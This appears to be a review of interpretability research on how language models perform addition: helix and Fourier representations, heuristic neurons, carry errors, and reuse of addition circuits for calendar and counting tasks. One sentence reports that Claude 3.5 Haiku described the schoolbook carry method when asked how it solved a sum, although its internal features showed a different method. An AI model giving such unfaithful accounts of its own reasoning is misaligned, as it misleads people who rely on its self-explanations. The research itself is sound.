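Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL after further training on addition. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it. For 15 + 93, for example, the layer 33 MLP block favoured even numbers, and the final answer was 108.

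Models seem to learn the circles from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on addition alone, it used only the long periods and was less accurate. It reached perfect test accuracy when they gave it a pretrained model's token vectors, which already contained the periods 2, 5 and 10. Addition may therefore depend on a representation of numbers that the model can also use for other tasks.

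In GPT-J, the Clock algorithm fits into the three-stage route like this:

1. The model represents 7 and 9 as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for 16.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of "16".

Several results support these steps. At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's vector better than the 27 directions of greatest variation did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used attribution patching to select 1% of GPT-J's neurons. With the rest set to their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to the selected neurons rose and fell with the same four periods, and replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters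 of the performance.

The evidence is weakest for how the model builds the new helix. Rotating one angle by another uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

For 252 and 324 degrees, this gives (−0.31)(0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) ≈ −0.81, which is the cosine of 216 degrees. The model would have to multiply one of 7's coordinates by one of 9's. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect it does something like this, but couldn't find the multiplication in GPT-J. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines.

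### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues describe the MLP neurons rather differently. They argue that a model does arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Others respond when one of the input numbers is in a certain range, or when dividing a number leaves a certain remainder (for example, when the number is even).

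Here is a simplified illustration for 7 + 9, in which each heuristic adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Possible answer | Between 10 and 19 | Even | 1 more than a multiple of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **16** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 26 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the heuristics can identify 16 alone, but it wins because it's the only number that fits all three.

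Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic accurately. They sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified for a type if its activity overlapped the expected pattern by more than 60%.

They then ablated all the neurons of one type and compared prompts that fit the heuristic with prompts that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on the others. In a second test, they chose neurons separately for each prompt. Ablating neurons whose heuristics fit the prompt reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number whose heuristics didn't. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This pattern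 held throughout the part of training that they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation only, and the rest were shared with at least one other operation. That is substantial reuse, but the neurons specific to each operation are a reason not to assume that one mechanism does all arithmetic.

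### Do the two accounts conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark present the Clock as an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues deny that models use a robust one. Much of this disagreement seems to be about the level of description. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that a small share of MLP neurons does most of the arithmetic. If a neuron responds when a sum is 1 more than a multiple of 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads a position on the circle of period 5. The two remainder heuristics in the illustration above also appear in the table of angles.

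*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) links the accounts most closely. It reports 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which fall into groups with different periods. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the right place on that group's circle. Individually, these neurons look like heuristics, but together they carry out something like the Clock. This suggests that calling the heuristics a "bag" understates how organised they are, at least in this model.

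The two accounts still differ in substance. If a model rotates a helix, the same operation should work for every pair of numbers in the range, whereas separate learned rules may cover some pairs well and others badly. The main experiments on each side don't settle this. Inserting a fitted helix shows that later layers can use that representation, but not how they use it. Ablating the heuristic neurons would also damage a Clock built from them.

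The model's mistakes also don't show whether it uses heuristics or a rotation. The prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors where too few heuristics applied. On the wrong prompts, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Either patchy rules or a noisy rotation could cause this.

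They also argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism, because many neurons respond to ranges of numbers. Some of these neurons could also get their input from the helix, since a wave with a period of 100 stays high over a broad range. A neuron that responds only to results from 150 to 180 is harder to explain with a single wave, though it could combine several waves.

There is good evidence that these models represent numbers with circles and a rough size, and that they use this representation to add. It is much less clear that they combine the numbers by a single rule.

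### Why carrying is difficult

When Llama 3 adds 7 and 9, it can write "16" as one token, so it doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1. The last digit comes from the small circles and the tens digit from the size. Many other models write one digit per token, starting on the left, so they have to write the first digit before the later ones that could change it.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models handle carries by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 293, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13, so the tens carry 1 and the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units. The units add up to 12 and carry 1, which brings the tens to 10 and makes the answer 402. A model that looked only at the tens would have to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

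In general, if the digits in the next column add up to *t* and that column could itself receive a carry of at most *c*, the carry into the current column lies between

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With two numbers, *c* is 1 and only *t* = 9 is ambiguous. With four numbers, *c* is 3, so any total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. This would explain why accuracy falls as the list of numbers gets longer.

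The next table shows how often each model wrote the correct hundreds digit, with 100 problems of each type.

| Type of problem | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry (231 + 124) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Carry from units to tens only (236 + 125) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Carry from tens to hundreds (252 + 163) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units (246 + 155) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
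| Tens add up to 9, no carry (256 + 142) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The errors occur mostly where the account predicts, but the models do better than a strict one-digit limit would allow. If a model had no information about the units, it would carry equally often in the last two types of problem, so its accuracies on the two would add up to 1. The models' accuracies add up to between 1.43 and 1.74.

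Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers. They describe such predictions as an upper bound, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%. The bound is also too high, because it treats all digit sums from 0 to 18 as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95%. The models probably have some weak information about the units, and a limited lookahead describes them better than a lookahead of exactly one digit.

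Causal evidence supports the part of the mechanism that uses the next digit. Baeumel and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on problems such as 347 + 231 = 578. They then took the neurons associated with the tens digit and replaced their activations with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of the original hundreds digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. Those neurons therefore pass a carry to the digit that the model is about to write.

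Llama 3 8B got every problem right in the last four rows of the table, because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. It had trouble when a carry crossed from one token to another. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the thousands digit, which belongs to the first token. The model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such cases. The 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy on that digit was 0.79 with no carry, 0.67 with a carry that started in the hundreds and 0.48 with one that started in the tens. So the difficulty depends on where a model divides the answer into tokens, and the larger model had it too.

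Similar errors persisted in much stronger models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that frontier models were poor at adding long numbers. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. The models either lined up the digits of the two numbers incorrectly or got a borderline carry wrong, by carrying when the digits added up to 9 or failing to carry when they added up to 10. The borderline errors were largely consistent with an independent chance *p* of failure at each such carry. A model would then get a problem with *n* borderline carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 2% chance of failure would give about 82% accuracy with ten of them.

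A blurred estimate of size might explain why models miss the carry from a digit total of 10. Limited lookahead doesn't explain it, because a total of 10 always produces a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which used probes to study Qwen3-4B, treats the carry as a continuous quantity rounded down to a whole number. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, one such quantity would be (47 + 55) / 100 = 1.02. A small error could push this below 1 and lose the carry. Missing the carry would then be the same kind of mistake as misjudging a size on the helix, though this connection is speculative.

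*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that if models have this much difficulty with carrying, which is essential to addition, the circuits researchers have found may be incidental to how models add. It also notes that an earlier study detected carries only with probes. The experiment on Gemma-2-9B provides causal evidence for carries from the next digit, but not for those from further away. Researchers found the Clock and the heuristics mainly in sums whose answers fit in one token, so neither yet explains long addition.

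The difficulty doesn't seem inherent in transformers. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained only to multiply, with a space before each digit of its answers. The model represents the incoming carry at each space, and the carry values lie along a ring. Large pretrained models may lack such a representation because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

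## Is the machinery for addition used outside plain sums?

Some questions require addition even though they don't look like sums. For example, you can find the month six months after August by adding 6 to 8 to get 14, then subtracting 12 to get 2, which is February. A language model that can add 6 and 8 might answer this way, or it might have learned to handle months separately. Feucht and colleagues investigated this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the study of Llama 3.1 8B that found the 28 addition neurons.

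### Six months after August

Engels and colleagues had given some reason to expect a separate procedure for months. They found that language models represent the months in a circle, in calendar order, and Llama's activations at the token for a month also show this circle. A model could get from August to February, six months later, by moving halfway around the circle, without using any numbers.

Llama's mistakes are evidence against this. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. But Llama correctly answered every question where the answer fell in the same calendar year, and only 55% of those where the count passed December. Its accuracy dropped similarly for weekdays and hours.

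Feucht and colleagues propose that the model adds first and deals with the calendar afterwards.

1. Attention copies "six" to the last token of the question at about layer 15, and "August" by layer 18.
2. The MLP block in layer 18 treats August as 8 and computes 6 + 8 = 14. It uses the Fourier features of ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.
3. Later layers convert 14 to February.

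The circle of months doesn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the model can hardly be using it for the addition in layer 18.

### Locating the sum

The first evidence for these steps comes from distributed alignment search. For each task, Feucht and colleagues searched the last token's activations for the starting point, the amount added and the answer. If they patch from "three months after January" into "one month after July", replacing the starting month should give February, replacing the amount should give October, and replacing the answer should give April.

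The table shows interchange intervention accuracy on held-out trials. The first two columns are for activations just before the layer 18 MLP block, and the last is for activations just after it.

| Task | Starting point | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

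After the block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests the block combined the month and the amount into a result. In plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate even before the block, perhaps because the model had already begun to mix them.

The searches ran separately for each task, so the method didn't guarantee that they would all lead to layer 18. But a single layer could contain several unrelated procedures, so these results alone don't show that the model uses the same procedure for months and plain sums.

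### Moving sums between tasks

If the model represents "six months after August" as 14, then a 14 from a plain sum should work in its place. Feucht and colleagues ran the prompt "6+8=" and patched the result into questions about months. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then answer "February" whatever the question was. Patching at layer 18 produced the predicted month about as often as the model correctly answers comparable questions without patching. For weekdays and hours, patching worked at least 40% of the time.

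They also patched in the other direction, from month problems into plain sums. Patching from "Six months after August" into a prompt such as "3+5=" should make the model answer "14". In more than 60% of trials, the model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The extra 100 probably appears because sums of months are small, so the model doesn't need to represent a hundreds digit and the patch doesn't specify one.

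Patching in this direction also shows that layer 18 still contains the full sum, before the model subtracts any 12s. "Two months after January" and "fourteen months after January" both lead to March, but their sums are 3 and 15. After patching, the model gave different numbers for such pairs. If the patch carried the finished answer and the model then turned March into 3, it would have given the same number for both.

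This also helps explain the model's errors. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. Feucht and colleagues patched the results from months questions that the model had answered wrongly into plain addition. The correct sum came out in 63% of these interventions, close to the success rate for months questions in general, so the sum seems to be about as available when the model fails as when it succeeds.

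The model seems to go wrong mostly when it converts the sum into a month. Its accuracy was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger sums. Patching in large sums from plain addition led to much the same wrong months, although the model had added those numbers correctly. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the conversion works.

Weekdays fit this account less well. Patching their results into plain addition gave regular answers, but these were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In a later experiment, the results made most sense with Saturday as day 0, which would make Monday day 2. The choice of starting number can't create a regular pattern, but Feucht and colleagues made it after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

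### Steering with circles from plain addition

The patches moved whole subspaces, which could contain more than the sum. Changing only the Fourier features is a more specific test. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find the circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18. The probes were not trained on any questions about months, but the sums in those questions also fell in the right order around the circles with small periods.

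They then moved the activations around these circles and checked the answer. To change the sum to a new number *n*, they set the position on the circle of period *T* to

α · r · (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where *r* is the activation's original distance from the centre and α is the strength of the intervention. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting *n* to 6 should change the answer to June. Averaged over all the questions, this kind of steering mostly produced the intended month, day or hour.

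Steering needed a strength of 10, which pushes the activation ten times as far from the centre as it was. Results also varied a good deal between questions. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary published by Goodfire, the research company where several of the researchers work, concedes that this makes the account "compelling, but incomplete". The model presumably has other information about the answer that an ordinary-sized change to the circles doesn't override. In the questions about months, the targets also ran only from 1 to 12, so the steering didn't test the conversion of larger sums.

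### The 28 neurons

The patching and steering experiments show that the tasks represent the sum in a common format. Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the same neurons compute the sum in each task. For each neuron in the layer 18 MLP block, they measured how much of the vector it adds to the residual stream lies in the subspace that holds the answer. With a cut-off they chose by eye, 28 neurons qualified for plain addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. Except for one hours neuron, all the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28 for addition.

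They then ablated these 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block. In a second experiment, they kept the 28 and ablated all the others in the block. The table gives the model's accuracy, with amounts of up to one full cycle for months, weekdays and hours.

| Task | No ablation | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
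| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Ablating the 28 neurons did more harm in every task than ablating the other 99.8% of the block. This is a much more demanding comparison than one with 28 random neurons. The model still did better than guessing without the 28, so other neurons must contribute. Keeping only the 28 caused errors mainly in sums of two large numbers, so some of the other contributing neurons probably have long periods.

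Individual neurons also behave similarly in each task. One neuron with a period of 10 shows the same pattern of activity for seven hours after 06:00 as for seven months after June. Two others register whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only those two, some of the probability moved from the right month to the months next to it.

The neurons may also do the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected but couldn't find in GPT-J. A neuron in Llama takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. In the hours task, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add is 1 more than a multiple of 5. Their product depends on the combination of the two numbers, as it must for the neuron to work out the sum on the circle of period 5. In 17 of the 28 neurons, each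 reading responded to a different number in this way. In plain addition, both readings of every neuron responded to both numbers, so the same neurons receive the inputs in a somewhat different form.

This is very good evidence of reuse. The tasks share neurons that behave alike, a result from one task works in another, and ablating the neurons damages all of the tasks. The evidence doesn't include a check that the same ablation spares tasks that don't involve adding. The findings also come from one model and don't cover questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", or ask how many months lie between two dates.

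### The same features in a larger variety of texts

Calculations with months and hours are still close to textbook sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for addition in less obvious places in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, most of them inactive at any time. They then traced which features influence which others on a given prompt.

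For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel.

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates another for sums that end in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The helix also separates a number's approximate size from its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers saw a different method in its features.

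The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical observations in which a measurement starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. In a table of costs that rise by $8,970 a row, the feature was active where about $27,000 becomes about $36,000. It was also active in academic references.

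Lindsey and colleagues studied one of these references in detail. It cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. If volume 1 came out in 1960, then volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The prediction involved five of the features from plain sums, along with features for the year the journal began. Replacing the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

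The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the next token. But other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues cover a much wider range of texts than the Llama study, but their evidence for each one is weaker. Only the journal example includes an intervention that changes the sum. The features belong to the imitation network, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also don't know how the model recognises that a row of dates or a journal reference requires addition. Their finding shows that an addition feature can work in text that looks nothing like arithmetic, but not how often this happens.

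### Counting on by one

Two studies from 2023 had already suggested that models treat months partly as numbers. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of attention head that turns an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" or "A" into "B". To find these heads, the researchers passed a token's starting vector through only the first MLP block and the head's value and output matrices, then checked which token in the sequence received the highest logit. They counted a head as a successor head if this was the correct successor for more than half of the tokens they tried. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

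A head can do this for several kinds of sequence if the model represents each item as the sum of two parts:

representation = position in the sequence + type of sequence

"February" would then combine a position, "second", with a type, "month". Gould and colleagues trained a method to separate these parts in Pythia-1.4B, then tested it on Roman numerals, which they hadn't used to train it. Combining the position of "VII" with the type of "January" gave "July", and combining it with the type of "Monday" gave "Sunday". Of the numerals up to XII, only I, V and X failed, which the model treated as letters. "I" is the ninth letter, so combining it with "January" gave "September".

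The position part is organised in tens. "February", "2", "32" and "twelve" share a feature for the last digit, 2. A probe trained only on numerals to identify last digits also worked for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. These shared last-digit features could be the basis for treating August as 8, although the Llama study didn't trace where that number comes from.

Editing the digit features could change the successor. Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edits worked for 53% of months and 89% of the numbers from 20 to 29. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards later items. They didn't work at all for letters or days of the week. So in both Pythia and Llama, months fit the number system better than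 weekdays do. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because weekdays have no single accepted numbering.

The head in Pythia also helps to write the abbreviation when a name such as "Generalized Single Step Single Solve" is followed by an opening bracket. Switching the head off can therefore harm two tasks that share no operation.

To continue a sequence in real text, a model also has to recognize that the text contains one. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that name one person born in February, another in March and a third in April, then stop where a fourth person's birth month should come. They compared the circuits for months, numerals and number words, and found four attention heads whose removal lowered performance by more than a quarter on all three kinds of sequence.

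The shared heads appear to have different roles. One in layer 4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. When a prompt had months in order and numerals out of order, that head connected the months but not the numerals. Another in layer 7 carries this information to the end of the prompt. A third, in layer 9, attends to the last member and promotes the next one, and the MLP block in the same layer performs most of the remaining computation.

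The heads matter more for some tasks than for others. Removing the layer 4 head reduced performance by 33% on numerals and 73% on months. Lan and colleagues also treat each MLP block as a single part, so different neurons inside the layer 9 block could be handling months and numerals. The Llama study resolves this uncertainty for addition by identifying individual neurons. Successor heads and addition neurons may still be different mechanisms. The heads move an item on by one, while the neurons combine two amounts, and they may share only the model's way of representing numbers.

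### When the model doesn't use it

A model with a reusable procedure for addition won't necessarily use it for every sum. Rewording the months question is enough to lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B was right 81% of the time when Feucht and colleagues simply asked what month comes a given number of months after another, but 51% of the time when the question was about a birthday and 19% when it was about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth. Ablating the 28 neurons lowered these scores, so the model was using them to some extent, but not well enough to get most answers right.

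Llama also did badly when the question stated the arithmetic openly, and was worse at such questions than at the ones about months, weekdays and hours, even for sums of the same size. For example, "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" asks for the remainder after dividing 14 by 12, which is the step that turns 14 into February. The mechanism that converts a sum into a month seems to be tied to the calendar.

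Writing the numbers as words causes even more errors. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (September 2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals, English, Spanish and Italian. A typical problem was "44 + 22 =", or "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English.

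For each format, the researchers used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP neurons at the last token, and called these the circuit for that format. They looked for neurons that favour a model's own answer to "44 + 22" over its own answer to "44 − 22". Looking for neurons that favour the right answer would have been misleading, because most models get most Italian problems wrong. The last column of the table below shows how strongly use of the numeral circuit on a problem correlated with solving it.

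| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the numeral circuit | Median correlation with solving a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.29 |

An index of 0.145 means that two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets, each with 1% of the neurons, would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits overlap with the numeral ones far more than expected by chance. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish. The trend was similar in Italian but not statistically significant.

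When a model barely used its numeral circuit on an individual problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. It was right more often when it used the circuit heavily, but it still often failed. We would expect this if the circuit were necessary for a sum but not sufficient, because the model also has to read the words correctly and express the answer.

de Varda and colleagues checked the estimates with real activation patching. They replaced the numeral circuit's activations on "forty-four minus twenty-two" with those from "forty-four plus twenty-two" and measured how far the model's preference moved towards its answer to the addition. The preference moved further on problems that the model could solve, and the relationship was much weaker for random neurons.

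Problem length may explain part of the correlation. Half of the problems had three numbers instead of two, and longer problems are probably harder and may also produce a weaker signal in the circuit. Use of the circuit still predicted success in Llama 3.1 8B after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, which should reflect some of this difficulty. But in Spanish and Italian, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success better than the circuit did. The overlap also doesn't show that the formats share a procedure, since the circuits are only sets of neurons.

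Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 13 models, can add at least some numbers written as words, since it handled "six months after August" without difficulty in the months questions. The numbers in the newer study had two or three digits, so the model had to build each one from several words. Each prompt began with a solved example in the same format, so the model presumably had to write its answer in words too. It could fail at either step even if its addition works. Researchers could test this by patching a sum from a problem in Italian into one in numerals, as Feucht and colleagues did with months.

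We might also expect a model to reuse its addition machinery to check a sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models compute arithmetic but fail to validate it, which they call the validation gap. According to de Varda and colleagues, that study identified "consistency" heads that check whether numbers align. A model that relies on such heads could detect that a solution gives 16 in one line and 17 in the next, but miss a wrong sum that the solution repeats. To catch that mistake, it would have to add the numbers again and compare the result with what is written.

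## Which other procedures are shared between tasks, and do they combine?

Language models seem to reuse other procedures besides addition. Researchers have found attention heads that help choose one word from a list, track how much of a text is left, and represent which task a prompt calls for. Such mechanisms would be most useful if a model could combine them in ways its training never covered. The clearest tests of whether models can do this come from small models.

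### Choosing one word from a list

Merullo and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium that each choose one of several words in the prompt. One chooses a name, as in the sentence about John giving a bottle of milk to Mary. The other chooses a colour. A typical colour prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. Before this, the prompt gives a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour.

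The circuits share 78% of their attention heads. The types of head do the following jobs.

| Type of head | Choosing the name | Naming the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect that "John" occurs twice | Detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
| Inhibition heads | Steer later attention away from "John" | Spread their signal over all the colours |
| Content-gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Carry "pencil" from the question to the last token |
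| Mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Attend to the colours and raise the logit of the one that gets most attention |
| Negative mover head | Lowers the logit of "John" | Almost inactive |

In both tasks, a repeated word determines what the mover heads copy. In one task the model must avoid the repeated name, and in the other it needs the colour of the repeated object. Three content-gatherer heads pass on the information about the object. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking three random heads from the same layers made no difference.

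Overlap alone doesn't show a shared algorithm, so Merullo and colleagues also tried to make the colour circuit behave like the name circuit. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. It evidently had trouble ruling out the wrong colours. Inhibition heads rule out the wrong name in the name task, so for each colour prompt the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours.

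| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The adjustment caused no new mistakes, but it isn't a practical repair, because directing the heads to the wrong answers requires knowing the right one. The gain from the negative mover head is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

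The inhibition heads provide better evidence of reuse, because they work largely through the mover heads. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, adjusting the inhibition heads reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours by an average of 8.7 percentage points and roughly tripled their contribution to the right answer. This is the effect we would expect from the name circuit, so the inhibition and mover heads seem to form a unit that can handle colours as well as names. In the colour task, GPT-2 Medium doesn't supply that unit with a useful signal. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns isn't available early enough for the inhibition heads to use.

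The mover heads, which carry out the last step of copying a word into the answer, are reused across tasks more widely than the parts that handle earlier steps. When the model completes "The capital of France is", four of the seven attention heads that promote the answer are mover heads from the name and colour circuits. These four are only a quarter of the parts in the capital circuit, which otherwise relies heavily on MLP blocks. The greater-than circuit shares even less with the name circuit, only 3 of its 18 parts.

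This reuse of heads may depend on model size. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each task in two larger versions of GPT-2. The lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in XL, four mover heads and a negative mover head from the name task's list played the same roles on colour prompts, although they mattered less there. A larger network can have several heads that do the same job, so two tasks may use the same kind of step without using the same heads. The GPT-2 models date from 2019, and the comparison in the larger versions was only preliminary.

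### Counting down to a length

Some texts have to end at a certain length, such as a table cell or an answer with a word limit. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handles this, starting with instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always got the length right for up to ten words, and at 24 words it was typically off by fewer than four.

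To find where the model holds the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the number. For example, the model's 12-word and 8-word sentences might begin with the same seven words. The researchers stopped the longer sentence after those seven words and inserted activations from the 8-word prompt at the token "-word". If these activations contain the target length, "telescope", the eighth word of the shorter sentence, should become a likely next word. It did when they patched at layers from about 4 to 18, but the effect almost disappeared at later layers. So later tokens must get the length from "-word" no later than layer 18.

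Only three attention heads in layer 18 carried a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to the sentence. Head 28 was most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 around the middle and head 30 at the end. Their combined output grew steadily and peaked just before the target length, whatever it was. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

A countdown has to depend on the difference between the current position and the target. An attention head computes its score by multiplying a query, which here contains the position, by a key, which contains the target length. If both were simply distances along a line, the score would be

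position × target.

At word 8, this would be 8 × 8 = 64 for an 8-word sentence and 8 × 20 = 160 for a 20-word one. The score would be higher for the sentence with twelve words still to go. If the position and the target are angles on a circle, the score is instead

cos(target angle − position angle).

If each word adds 10 degrees (an invented figure), word 8 scores cos 0° = 1 for the 8-word sentence and cos 120° = −0.5 for the 20-word one. The score peaks when the position matches the target. Adding a fixed offset to one of the angles makes the score peak a few words earlier, so several heads with different offsets can together track the whole countdown.

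The curves in Llama are more complicated than a circle but work similarly. For heads 24 and 30, queries were most similar to keys when the position roughly equalled the target length. Head 28's queries matched keys for somewhat longer targets, which fits its earlier peak. This matching may be why counting down uses a curve, while comparing two written numbers doesn't, since it only requires their order.

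### From stated lengths to inferred ones

Most texts don't state how long they should be. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the heads also use a length the model has to infer. They gave the model two random strings of letters and digits of equal length, each in backticks, followed by a third. The model predicted that the third string would end at about the same length.

The model stores the target length in its activations at the closing backticks. In one experiment, the original strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters, and the researchers replaced the activations at their closing backticks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as if the prompt had contained short strings.

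They also compared the keys for stated lengths with the keys for lengths inferred in random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind whose key was most similar. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The slope acts as a conversion rate between units such as words and characters.

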